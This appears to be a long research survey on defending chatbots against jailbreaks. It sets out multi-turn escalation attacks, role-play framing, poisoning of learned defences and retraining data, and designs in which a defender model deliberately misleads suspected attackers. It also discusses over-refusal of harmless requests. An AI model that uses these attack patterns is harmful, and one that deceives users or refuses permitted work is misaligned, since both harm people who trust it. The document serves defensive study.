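A defence that learns from users gives attackers a way to influence it. Suppose someone uses the screenwriter message to obtain an ending, and the system writes the rule "If the request asks the assistant to play a screenwriter, refuse." The rule blocks that jailbreak, but it also blocks every film student who uses the same framing. Someone who wanted to make the assistant useless could repeat this with other common kinds of request.

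An attacker can also try to make a defence more permissive. In MAAG, the agents' verdict determines whether a message enters memory as an attack or as harmless. If an attacker finds variants of a jailbreak that the agents misjudge, each one stored in long-term memory as harmless makes the next variant look more harmless. The short-term memory is meant to prevent this, but Leng and colleagues did not test it against an attacker trying to corrupt it.

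Feedback from users creates a similar problem for reinforcement learning. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) give the example of a chatbot that compliments a user and treats the user's reaction as its reward. A malicious user can respond angrily to teach it that the compliment was a mistake. They also cite the chatbot Tay, which Twitter users deliberately taught to make offensive remarks.

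Zhang and colleagues calculated how far an attacker must be able to change each reward to control what the agent learns. The attack is bound to fail if the largest possible change is below:

(1 − γ) × gap / 2

Here γ is the discount factor, and the gap is the smallest difference in value, across all states, between the best action and the next best. When the film assistant received the screenwriter message, asking a question was worth 0.7 and refusing −0.4, a difference of 1.1. If no other state has a smaller difference and γ is 0.9, the limit is 0.1 × 1.1 / 2 = 0.055. Attackers who change each reward by less than this can't stop the assistant from eventually learning to ask.

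That margin is small compared with how much a dishonest user could change the reward. Answering at once is worth −0.5, and an attacker who wants the assistant to do so can succeed if they can change the reward by more than (1 + γ)/2 × 1.2 = 1.14. If the reward depends on the user's reaction, an attacker who poses as a satisfied student can turn the −4 for giving away an ending into the +1 for answering a student, a change of 5.

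The theory assumes an attacker who can alter every reward and knows how the agent learns, while real attackers control only some of the feedback. It also covers a simple form of reinforcement learning that stores a separate value for each state and action, not large language models. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good and bad actions differ widely in value, which would force an attacker to alter the rewards more.

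Poisoned conversations can do similar damage when developers use them for retraining. In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) reproduced an attack on a chatbot that learns periodically from recent conversations. They used language models to pose as ordinary users and hold toxic conversations with it. In one version, the conversations trained the chatbot to respond offensively to a trigger phrase. After retraining, 62% of its replies to messages with the phrase were toxic. An existing filter reduced this to 16%, and Optimus, the researchers' own defence, reduced it to 0.04%. In another version, without a trigger, the chatbot gave toxic replies to 55% of toxic messages with no defence, 18% with the filter and 0.6% with Optimus.

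Optimus uses a safety-trained model to classify whether each conversation is safe to continue. When the model flags a conversation, Optimus replaces the reply with a harmless one rather than just deleting the conversation. It fine-tunes the chatbot on the resulting data, then trains it to prefer each replacement to the original reply. This teaches the chatbot what to say in such conversations, which can also help where the classifier missed a toxic example.

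In a separate experiment, Cheruvu and colleagues trained a Llama-2 chatbot on data containing 30% as many offensive examples as ordinary ones. The chatbot gave toxic replies to 51% of toxic messages without a defence, 28% when the researchers only deleted flagged examples, and 1.2% with the full method. The classifier that scored the replies missed about 40% of toxic ones in its own evaluation, so the true rates are probably higher. These experiments poisoned a chatbot's training data, and the method would not carry over directly to a detector, whose training data need correct labels more than better replies.

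A change to either kind of defence can be tested before it takes effect. Peng and colleagues required their regular expressions to let a list of harmless messages through. A similar test could have rejected the rule against screenwriters if the list had included requests from film students. Hu and Hooi's defence has no such test, and a new rule applies from the next message.

### The delay before an update

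The longer staff spend testing an update, the longer a new attack keeps working. Suppose a jailbreak reveals 40 endings a day, and the film service's monitor has a 10% chance of detecting each success. On average, the monitor first detects the attack on its tenth success. If staff then need two days to write, test and release an update, another 80 attacks succeed, for a total of about 90. Detecting half of all successes would reduce that total to about 82, while cutting the update time to an hour would reduce it to about 12.

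Hu and Hooi's system nearly removes this delay because it rates a reply and writes a rule before the next message. But their published procedure still sends the user a reply it has just rated as harmful. An operator could withhold that reply, but every user would then wait longer for replies.

To shorten the delay, Peng and colleagues recommend monitoring, automated updates, and rewards for reporting jailbreaks. They expect rapid response to work better when an attacker needs a long series of replies to do damage, or when people first try a new jailbreak on something minor, such as making the model repeat a swear word. The operator then has a chance to update the defence before anyone uses the jailbreak for something worse. They warn that rapid response alone may be inadequate where a single reply could cause serious harm.

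## How can a defender judge a user's intent over several turns?

A defence can learn only from attacks that it or its operator notices, and an attacker who spreads a request over several turns may never send a message that looks like an attack. Suppose a film assistant must not reveal the killer in a thriller with four suspects. A user asks who the suspects are, and the assistant lists the names, which are on the poster. The user then asks which of them return in the sequel, and the assistant names three, who were already in the casting news. Finally, the user asks whether the killer is in the sequel. If the assistant says no, the user knows that the killer is the fourth suspect.

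The user never asks for the ending, and a fan who has seen the film could send any of these messages. Only the sequence suggests that the user is ruling out suspects. In Crescendo, a well-known multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker also hides the aim by spreading it across messages. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) describes successful Crescendo attacks that begin with an informational, historical or fictional question and narrow the topic until the model itself supplies the harmful content.

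### Why scoring each message separately fails

A detector that scores one message at a time might give the three questions 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. At a threshold of 0.5, all of them pass. A threshold of 0.25 would stop the last question, but it would also stop every fan who asks whether the killer returns.

In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the assumption that a detector needs only the latest message and the reply before it. Their detector keeps a running summary of the conversation as a list of numbers, which it updates after each message. On 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations, it reached an F1 of 84%, compared with 67% for the guard models Llama Prompt Guard 2 and Granite Guardian. The researchers work for a company that sells such defences, and they had trained the detector on other examples from some of the test's sources.

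Scoring each message separately also causes more false alarms in long conversations, because every message is another chance for a mistake. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages, independently of each other, it flags about 40% of harmless ten-message conversations. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, tested their detector on attacks that disguise words with a cipher and spread the instructions over several turns. It flagged 51.2% of harmless conversations when it scored each message alone and 22.0% when it scored all the user's messages so far. Accuracy rose from 77.2% to 89.3%. Since about 63% of the test conversations were attacks, these figures imply that the share of attacks caught rose only from about 94% to 96%, so including the history mainly reduced false alarms.

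But adding more text to the input does not always help. Sheta and colleagues extended GradSafe, the gradient-based detector, to conversations. They tested it on 537 human-written multi-turn jailbreaks, 149 successful Crescendo attacks and 2,000 mostly harmless conversations from WildChat. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

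| Attacks and model | Highest score of any single message | Score of all user messages together |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Written by people, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Crescendo, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Using the whole history made the detector worse on Llama. Sheta and colleagues suggest that the harmless messages dilute the signal from the harmful one, but that does not explain why the whole history helped on Qwen. Crescendo attacks scored lower than ordinary conversations, partly because the detector read only the user's messages and the harmful content appeared in the replies. The false-positive rate also depended heavily on the test data, since a threshold that flagged 9% of artificial harmless conversations flagged 91% of real ones.

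### Intent as a hidden variable

A defender needs a way to interpret each message in light of earlier ones. Researchers often start from a Markov decision process, which describes a task by its states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2026) apply it to dialogue in *Robust Critics*. Each new state is the old conversation plus the assistant's reply and the user's response.

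The user's intent influences the response, but the defender cannot observe it. A process with a hidden part is called partially observable, and the defender has to act on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible intent. *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable* (2026), which deals with AI agents that retrieve documents, gives the exact rule for updating a belief. For a hidden intent, it becomes:

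new belief(i′) ∝ P(message | i′, last reply) × Σ P(i′ | i, last reply) × old belief(i)

The sum over the user's possible earlier intents i allows for a change in intent, such as a curious user turning hostile after a refusal. If intent stays the same, the sum equals the old belief in i′, and the rule is Bayes' theorem.

Suppose 5% of the film assistant's users are hostile, meaning they want the ending. The table shows how the three questions change the probability that this user is one of them. The middle columns give invented figures for how often each kind of user would send the message at that point.

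| The user asks | Hostile users | Harmless users | Probability of hostility afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the suspects are | 30% | 20% | 7% |
| Which suspects return | 40% | 10% | 24% |
| Whether the killer is in the sequel | 60% | 5% | 79% |

For the last row, the calculation is 0.24 × 0.60 = 0.144 for a hostile user and 0.76 × 0.05 = 0.038 for a harmless one. The probability that the user is hostile is then 0.144 ÷ (0.144 + 0.038), or about 0.79. The figures in this row depend on the earlier questions, because someone who already knows which suspects return can use the answer to identify the killer. Without those questions, a hostile user might be only three times as likely as a harmless one to send the same message, which would raise the probability of hostile intent from 5% to 14%.

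This difference changes whether the assistant should answer. In the screenwriter example, giving away an ending loses 4 points and any other outcome gains or loses 1, so refusing is better than answering once the probability of hostility exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. A defender that follows the whole conversation refuses the third question, while one that sees only the last message answers it.

A later message can also make a user look less suspicious. In an example from *Useless but Safe?* (2026), a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, then explains that they are taking a marketing course. The paper finds that follow-ups like this make replies more useful with little loss of safety. Merely pushing back makes replies less useful and no safer. But the paper's simulated users are all harmless. Suppose the film user says they have already seen the thriller and are writing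 a review. If harmless users are three times as likely as hostile ones to say this, the probability of hostility falls from 79% to 56%. If attackers learn to say it as often as harmless users do, the probability stays at 79%.

Real users can have any number of intentions, and nobody knows how often each would lead to a given message, so defenders have to approximate the update. *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable* uses a written summary of the current belief, and removing it made the defence 26.4 percentage points worse. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to estimate the probability of a jailbreak directly from the conversation. The classifier could raise an alarm at the first turn where the estimate crosses a threshold. TurnGate, one of several recent methods listed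 in *SpecGuard* (2026), looks for the earliest turn at which the user would have everything needed to cause harm. In the film example, that turn is the answer to the third question. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks* uses a learned safety barrier, and *Playing Along* (2026) uses a defender that tries to mislead the attacker.

Researchers also disagree about which behaviour reveals an attack. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) cites a finding that multi-turn jailbreaks work about as well as repeated single-turn attempts, and that each further attempt adds less to the chance of success. If so, a defender should pay more attention to persistence, such as rephrasing a request after a refusal, than to gradual escalation.

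### How Dialogue Critic Guided Sampling works

In *Robust Critics*, Belaire and colleagues propose Dialogue Critic Guided Sampling (DCGS), which asks a language model to guess the user's intent and uses reinforcement learning to choose among the guesses. At each turn, the system works as follows:

1. The language model reads the conversation and writes several guesses about what the user wants, each with an instruction for how to respond. The default number, K, is five.
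2. A critic scores each guess by the reward it expects over the rest of the conversation if the assistant acts on that guess.
3. The system draws one guess at random, giving higher-scoring guesses a better chance.
4. The model writes several replies based on that guess. A second critic scores them, and the system draws one in the same way.

The language model's weights never change. Each critic is a small network that reads the last layer of a frozen open model, so an operator can also use DCGS with a commercial model whose internals are inaccessible. DCGS adjusts to the conversation, but it does not learn after release unless the operator retrains the critics.

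The reward has two parts, each worth 0 or 1. The assistant earns the first for giving a harmless user what they asked for, as judged by a language model. It earns the second whenever a guard model such as Llama Guard classifies the reply as safe. During training, the simulator has access to whether the user is harmless, so it can calculate the total.

| | Harmless user | Hostile user |
|---|---|---|
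| Assistant gives what the user wants | 2 | 0 |
| Assistant refuses | 1 | 1 |

Over a single turn, answering is better than refusing when the probability that the user is hostile is below 50%. Wrongly refusing a user and allowing a successful attack are therefore equally bad under this reward, which may not suit an operator for whom one harmful reply is much worse than one wrong refusal.

The published reward could have the unintended effect of training a critic to favour making harmless users wait. The simulated conversation ends once the assistant has helped a harmless user, so helping immediately earns 2. With Belaire and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, refusing safely for three turns earns 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97. Their reported completion rates measure whether users got an answer, but not how many turns it took.

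Like the critic in the screenwriter example, the first critic learns by moving its estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next turn. With this method, called temporal-difference learning, what happens at the third question can raise or lower the estimate for a guess about the first. Belaire and colleagues also add two fixed guesses during training, that the user is harmless and that the user is malicious, so that training always covers both possibilities.

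The second critic identifies which parts of a reply contributed to the reward. Belaire and colleagues mask one or two tokens of a finished reply and measure how much the reward changes. They include pairs because two words can cancel each other out, as two negatives do. This reward includes a bonus for replies similar in meaning to the chosen guess. A candidate reply's score is the average value of its tokens.

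### Choosing among three guesses

Suppose the user has just asked whether the killer is in the sequel, and the model produces three guesses. DCGS turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum.

| Guess about the user | Critic's score | e to the power of the score | Probability of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
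| Has seen the film and is curious about the sequel | 0.9 | 2.46 | 26% |
| Is working out who the killer is | 1.6 | 4.95 | 53% |
| Wants casting news | 0.7 | 2.01 | 21% |

If the system draws the second guess, the model might decline to discuss the killer and offer to describe the sequel's setting. With either of the others, it would probably answer and give away the ending. In this example, the system doesn't draw the critic's highest-scored guess almost half the time, because the scores are close together. Dividing the scores by 0.2 before applying the softmax would raise that guess's probability to 96%.

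The selection probabilities in DCGS also differ from the belief in a Bayesian update because they combine how likely an intention is and how bad a mistake would be in one number. The critic estimates how well things will go if the assistant acts on a guess, so a suspicious guess can score highly just because refusing is safe. The combined number is enough for choosing a reply, but staff who read the chosen guess should not assume it is the most probable explanation of the user's behaviour.

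### What the guarantee covers

Belaire and colleagues prove that, for any finite number of guesses, the average critic score after selection is at least as high as the average for guesses drawn directly from the language model. In the example, a random choice averages 1.07 and the softmax choice averages 1.23.

The proof uses weights proportional to e^(λ × score), which are equal for all guesses at λ = 0 and match the softmax at λ = 1. As λ rises, the weighted average score changes at a rate equal to the variance of the scores. Variance can't be negative, so the average never falls.

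This argument holds for any set of scores, including wrong ones. Suppose the user in the example is really a fan who has seen the film. Acting on the suspicious guess then earns 1, and acting on either of the others earns 2. A random choice earns 1.67 on average, but the softmax choice earns only 1.47, even though its average critic score is higher. The theorem guarantees better conversations only to the extent that the critic's estimates are correct. The abstract of *Robust Critics* makes a stronger claim, describing the result as a guaranteed improvement in expected return.

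The selection also depends on which guesses the model makes. If the model thinks of the suspicious explanation 10% of the time, five independent guesses will all miss it in about 59% of cases (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The published instructions make this less likely by having the model write the guesses one after another and vary them. However, the theorem assumes independent guesses, and guesses written this way are not independent.

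### The sign of the regret term

The robust version of DCGS adds another critic, which is supposed to protect against guesses that work well only if the user is harmless. Its signal at each turn is r(s, z) − r_min(s), the reward for the chosen guess minus the lowest reward among all the guesses. The critic estimates δ, the discounted sum of this signal over the conversation. The system then applies the softmax to:

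β × Q(s, z) − (1 − β) × δ(s, z)

Here Q(s, z) is the original critic's estimate for guess z in conversation s. The default value of β is 0.2, so δ has a weight of −0.8. Because δ is larger for guesses that do better than the worst one, this negative weight penalises good guesses. Suppose the user is hostile, this is the last turn, and only the suspicious guess leads to a refusal. That guess earns 1 and the other two earn 0. Q and δ are then both 1 for the suspicious guess and 0 for the others, which gives combined scores of −0.6, 0 and 0. The suspicious guess has a 22% chance of being chosen, compared with 33% for a random choice and 58% with the original critic alone.

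The minus sign does make sense in the earlier work from which DCGS takes the idea. *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2023) studies agents whose observations an attacker can alter. It defines regret as how much lower the same action's reward could be if the observation were false. In the film example, answering a user who seems harmless has a reward of 2, but the reward is 0 if the user is hostile, so the regret is 2. Refusing has a reward of 1 in both cases, so its regret is 0. Subtracting regret therefore favours caution. DCGS instead takes the minimum over different guesses, so its regret measures how good a guess is rather than risk.

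The formula could still have a useful effect on later turns. If both critics are exact, it is equivalent to −0.6 × Q + 0.8 × M when β is 0.2, where M is the discounted sum of the lowest rewards at this and later turns. The second term favours guesses that lead to conversations in which even the worst guess earns a fairly high reward. But the first term penalises expected reward, as it does whenever β is below 0.5. The theorem also applies to this combined score, so it would not guarantee more reward for the robust version, even with perfect critics.

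In the experiments, the robust version usually defended better than the original, and β = 0.2 worked best of the values from 0.1 to 0.9. These results are hard to reconcile with a formula that favours bad guesses. The code may use a different sign or definition, or the effect on later turns may be stronger than the effect on the current one.

### Results against simulated attackers

Most safety datasets contain single messages, so Belaire and colleagues built a simulator in which a language model plays the user and pursues a request from a dataset over several turns. They took requests from CARES-18k, which contains clinical questions, along with WildJailbreak, HarmBench and RedBench, which includes harmless prompts that resemble attacks. A defence succeeds if the assistant neither gives a harmful reply nor tries to help the attacker. The table shows the percentage of attacked conversations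 in which the defence succeeded and, except for HarmBench, the percentage of harmless requests completed.

| Method | CARES-18k | WildJailbreak | RedBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGS, original version | 56.1 / 97.5 | 60.5 / 99.0 | 56.6 / 97.5 | 44.5 |
| DCGS, robust version | 62.5 / 95.0 | 69.0 / 90.0 | 64.6 / 95.0 | 68.1 |
| CAT, adversarially trained | 65.0 / 80.0 | 30.0 / 65.0 | 34.4 / 75.8 | 26.2 |
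| DCR, trained to reduce over-refusal | 17.3 / 82.8 | 23.2 / 93.1 | 56.7 / 99.0 | 49.0 |
| TPO, revises its replies | 14.0 / 95.0 | 60.0 / 90.0 | 52.1 / 99.2 | 38.9 |

Robust DCGS has the highest defence rate on every dataset except CARES-18k, where CAT is 2.5 points ahead but completes only 80% of harmless requests. Belaire and colleagues tested five trained versions on 100 dataset entries each. Even if all 500 entries had been attacks, each defence rate would have a standard error of about 2 points, so CAT's lead could be due to chance, but its lower completion rate is a much clearer difference. Robust DCGS still failed in about a third of attacked conversations.

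Both versions in the table use Zephyr-7B, an open model. With Qwen3.5-9B, the robust version defended in 72% to 90% of attacked conversations, depending on the dataset. With a Llama model, it did slightly worse than the original version on WildJailbreak (71.4% vs. 72.4%), so the regret term does not always help.

Belaire and colleagues also used critics built on Zephyr-7B to choose among guesses and replies written by GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI. The table gives the same two percentages.

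| Setting | CARES-18k | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini alone | 45.9 / 99.0 | 48.3 / 98.0 |
| With medium reasoning | 50.0 / 99.4 | 50.8 / 97.9 |
| With original DCGS | 58.1 / 96.0 | 61.3 / 98.5 |
| With robust DCGS | 75.5 / 96.2 | 71.3 / 98.5 |

On the clinical questions, the robust version raised the defence rate by almost 30 points and lowered completion by about 3 points. Letting the model reason for longer raised the defence rate by only 4 points, so longer reasoning alone probably doesn't explain the gain. The published results do not include a closer comparison that uses the same guesses and replies but chooses among them at random, so some of the benefit may come simply from asking the model to consider the user's intent.

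The simulated attackers follow an escalation script. For the clinical dataset, they are instructed to begin with innocent health questions, build up context gradually and make the real request only after enough conversation. They respond to what the assistant says but do not learn from failed attempts. Many of the simulated harmless patients are also instructed to approach their question gradually, so the critics can't succeed just by treating a slow approach as suspicious. However, the critics were trained in the same simulator that Belaire and colleagues used for the test, though on different dataset entries. The rival methods were not trained in it, and real attackers do not have to follow the script.

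## Can a defence block attacks without spoiling the conversation?

When a defence flags a message as a possible attack, the system still has to reply, and the user may be harmless. A good reply withholds the forbidden content and preserves dialogue coherence, which is how well a reply fits the preceding conversation and keeps it going.

Suppose a user asks the film assistant to play the screenwriter, tell the crew how the suspense was built, and read them the last page. The request could come from a film student or from someone who wants the ending. The assistant has at least six options.

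| Response | What the assistant does | Effect on a harmless student |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Says that it can't help | Learns nothing about suspense |
| Change the subject | Offers to talk about baking | Learns nothing and loses the thread |
| Ask | Asks whether the user wants the technique or the plot | Needs one more turn |
| Answer the safe part | Explains the suspense and says it will leave out the last page | Gets most of the answer |
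| Rewrite the reply | Drafts an answer, finds the killer's name in it and writes a new one | Gets the technique and may notice nothing missing |
| Play along misleadingly | Reads out an invented last page with the wrong killer | Believes a false ending |

Refusing and changing the subject are the easiest defences to build, because the system does not have to work out which part of the request is harmful. But models tend to refuse bluntly. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 90% of refusals were explicit and only 3% began with an explanation, which people often use to soften a refusal. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that users escalate or leave when a model repeats the same refusal, and recommends following a refusal with a way forward, such as acknowledging the user's point of view.

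### Removing the cause of a toxic reply

An early study of this problem is Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*. Xu and colleagues had already shown that a chatbot could avoid toxic replies by switching to a random safe topic. Mehrabi and colleagues wanted to avoid the toxic reply but stay on the topic. Their defence works as follows:

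1. A classifier called Toxic-bert checks the chatbot's draft reply. If the draft is not toxic, the chatbot sends it.
2. If it is toxic, the system finds the word in the draft that contributed most to the classifier's verdict.
3. The system then finds the word in the user's message that did most to produce that word in the draft.
4. It masks the word in the user's message, generates a new reply and checks it again. If the new reply is still toxic, it masks more words.

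A similar defence for the film assistant would need a classifier that recognises spoilers. If the draft reply named the killer, the system might trace the name to the words "last page" and mask them. The assistant would then receive only the question about suspense and answer it.

The researchers tested the defence on 100 ten-turn conversations with DialoGPT, an early chatbot model, and attacked the chatbot on the third turn. In their most natural attack, a trigger word led the attacking model to write ten messages that fitted the conversation, and the attacker sent the most toxic one. These messages averaged a perplexity of about 160, compared with 39 for conversations without an attack and about 10 million for an older attack that used gibberish. A perplexity filter with a cut-off of 1,000 would therefore miss most of them.

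Masking and topic switching both eliminated toxic replies to the automated attacks, as measured by Toxic-bert. This is unsurprising, since both defences use Toxic-bert to decide when to replace a reply, and masking continues until the new reply passes. When the researchers wrote attacks themselves, one round of masking removed 70% of the toxic replies. They also applied one round to the text generator GPT-2 on 100,000 prompts, which reduced toxic outputs by 81% as measured by Toxic-bert, but by only 31% and 23% as measured by two other classifiers.

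Crowdworkers rated 27 conversations for each defence on a scale from 1 to 3, with three workers rating each conversation. They rated masking highest for fluency and relevance. Topic switching scored poorly for relevance and lower than masking for the coherence of the whole conversation. The sample was small and the workers agreed with each other only moderately, but the poor ratings for topic switching are what one would expect from a random change of subject.

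Mehrabi and colleagues used toxicity classifiers and, for the attacks, perplexity as automatic measures, but they did not automatically measure the coherence of the defended replies. Perplexity alone is a poor substitute, because an offer to talk about baking is fluent English even when it has nothing to do with the conversation. A better measure would compare the reply's perplexity with and without the preceding conversation, since a reply that fits should be easier to predict with that context.

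Masking also depends on finding the particular words responsible, so it may fail when no single word makes a reply toxic, as Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge. Other methods use a toxicity detector to steer the choice of each word as the chatbot writes. In *Mitigating Toxicity in Dialogue Agents through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Villate-Castillo, Sanz and Del Ser point out that this can make replies incoherent. They instead used reinforcement learning to train the chatbot BlenderBot itself, and reduced its toxicity from 24% to 5%.

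### Keeping a suspected attacker talking

An attacker who gets a refusal knows the attempt has failed and can reword it and try again. Two designs from 2026 are meant to prevent this by misleading the attacker.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks*, divide the work among four agents based on GPT-5. The first scores how suspicious the conversation is and can delay the reply or make it vague. The second writes decoys, which look helpful but contain nothing harmful, and the third records the attacker's tactics. The fourth chooses whether to monitor, delay, mislead, refuse or escalate. The suspicion score at turn t is:

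score = σ( Σ λ^(t−k) × f(xₖ) )

Here f(xₖ) is the first agent's assessment of message k, and σ is again the logistic function. The decay factor λ makes older messages count for less.

The researchers tested the design on harmful requests that an attacker rephrases and then puts into jailbreak templates. GPT-4 judged whether each reply was harmful, misleading or a refusal. To check the effect on ordinary users, they ran the system on MT-Bench-101, a collection of harmless multi-turn conversations, and scored the replies for seven qualities, including accuracy, clarity and use of context. The table gives the percentages of successful attacks and misleading replies, and the average quality score out of ten without and with the defence.

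| Protected model | Attack success, best rival defence | Attack success, cooperative agents | Misleading replies | Quality on harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 30.3 | 8.43 → 7.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8 | 2.6 | 33.4 | 8.33 → 7.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 38.7 | 9.31 → 7.71 |

Li and colleagues report that their design cuts attack success by an average of 69% relative to the average of five rival defences. Compared with the best rival for each model, the improvement is large only on GPT-5. GPT-4 judged which replies were misleading, so the reported rate of misleading replies does not show that an attacker would believe them.

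DeepSeek-V3's average quality score fell by 1.6 points, which is hard to accept as the marginal loss that Li and colleagues describe. Its scores for accuracy, clarity, completeness and engagement fell by only 0.3 to 0.8 points, so unless that average is wrong, the larger losses were in depth, politeness and use of context. A loss in use of context would be a loss of coherence. The defence also adds 1.2 to 1.5 seconds per turn, which Li and colleagues consider an advantage because the delay hinders a persistent attacker more than an ordinary user.

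The defender in *Playing Along* has a harder task, because it must leave the attacker believing something false. In one scenario, the attacker knows that an employee called Diana works in the Operations division and wants to find out her department and team. Both sides know the company's structure, so if the defender names a team from another division, the attacker can tell that it is lying. The defender therefore has to find out what the attacker already knows and invent an answer that fits.

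The attacker, played by Gemini 3 Flash, starts with a trust score of 5 and lowers it when the defender is evasive or contradicts itself. It ends the conversation if the score reaches zero. The defender learns by a variant of GRPO with two rewards. The defender gets 1 if the attacker leaves confident of a wrong answer and has learned nothing new that is true. It gets another 1 for correctly estimating what the attacker knew at the start. The table shows how often each defender fooled the attacker, in per cent.

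| Defender | Attacker has prior knowledge | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, instructed to refuse | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, instructed to infer beliefs and mislead | 13.2 | 36.0 |
| Trained only to fool the attacker | 34.4 | 46.7 |
| Trained only to estimate the attacker's knowledge | 40.6 | 43.6 |
| Trained on both rewards | 42.4 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.4, instructed but not trained | 26.7 | 51.1 |
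| Gemini 3 Pro, instructed but not trained | 34.4 | 57.8 |

The trained defenders are versions of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model. Training on both rewards made it better than Gemini 3 Pro against attackers with prior knowledge, but not over all scenarios. Learning to estimate the attacker's knowledge helped the defender deceive, even without a reward for deception. In a separate test, telling the untrained Qwen model what the attacker knew raised its success in the harder scenarios from 16.7% to 59.4%. This suggests that working out what the attacker knows is harder than inventing the lie.

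Even the best defender failed to fool most attackers who had prior knowledge. Its success rate fell further, from 42.4% to 34.4%, against an attacker who pretended to know more than it did. When a deception fails, the attacker may have only become suspicious, without learning any secrets. Similarly, the 0.3% for refusing means that the attacker almost always knew it had not succeeded, not that refusal gave away secrets.

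### When the suspected attacker is an honest user

Both designs would deceive an honest user whom the system mistakes for an attacker. A student who is refused an answer knows to look elsewhere, but one who receives a convincing false ending may put it in an essay. The harm could be much greater if the question were about a medicine.

*Playing Along* assumes that every user is hostile and treats telling honest users from attackers as a separate problem. It suggests placing a guard classifier in front of the defender, so that the defender would act only after the guard had flagged a user. It takes no position on whether models should be allowed to mislead people. Li and colleagues do test for false alarms. On an equal mix of attacks and harmless messages, their system caught 98% of the attacks and flagged 9% of the harmless messages. They defend this result as reflecting a deliberately cautious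 setting.

These replies don't answer the objection, because the classifier's mistakes determine who gets deceived. Precision falls when attacks are rare, so even a good classifier may flag mostly honest users. Suppose 1 message in 1,000 is hostile, and a detector has 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. Out of 100,000 messages, it flags 90 of the 100 hostile ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. About 4% of the 2,088 alarms are therefore correct. Perfect recall would raise that share only to 4.8%. For half the alarms to be correct at 90% recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Li and colleagues' system has 98% recall and a 9% false-positive rate, so about 1% of its alarms would be correct at the same attack rate.

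The assistant's response to an alarm should therefore depend on how much harm an attack could cause. In the earlier screenwriter example, giving away the ending lost 4 points, any other mistake lost 1, and any success gained 1. If 4.3% of flagged users are hostile, answering is worth about 0.78 on average and refusing about −0.91, so the assistant should answer despite the alarm. If a successful attack lost 100 points, answering would be worth about −3.35, and refusing would be better. Asking a question would be better still, at 0.7, provided that users answered it honestly. Deceiving a student does more damage than refusing one, so the assistant needs stronger evidence to deceive than to refuse.

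A second check can supply some of that evidence. If another detector with the same error rates examined the 2,088 flagged messages, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would flag 81 attacks and about 40 harmless messages, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be right. In practice the improvement would probably be smaller, because a harmless message that one detector wrongly flags often contains something that leads the other to flag it too.

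### Tests for over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Such requests are rare in ordinary conversations, so researchers use special sets of prompts to measure over-refusal. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes XSTest, which pairs safe prompts, such as how to "kill a process", with unsafe ones that use similar words. OR-Bench is much larger and includes a subset of 1,319 especially difficult safe prompts. Its prompts average 18 words, compared with 8 in XSTest, according to *DDOR* (2026).

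The scoring method affects how much over-refusal a test finds. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains that a guard model checking replies for harm can't detect over-refusal, because a needless refusal contains nothing harmful. Some researchers therefore search replies for typical refusal phrases such as "I can't help", but this could miss an assistant that avoids the question by changing the subject. OR-Bench's method uses a language model to sort replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses this method and counts both kinds of refusal.

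*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models, most of them from earlier generations. The table shows some of its OR-Bench results, in per cent.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12 | 0.30 |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26 | 29.71 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70 | 11.70 |

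Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (−0.03). Airavata, for instance, refused two-fifths of the harmless prompts and still answered many harmful ones. A model can therefore become safer without refusing more harmless requests, if training makes it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Within a single detector, the threshold still creates a trade-off between blocking attacks and allowing harmless requests.

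Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B complied with almost half of the WildJailbreak attacks even after self-play training, so its apparently excellent results do not mean that it resists jailbreaks. An operator has to test over-refusal and resistance to disguised requests separately.

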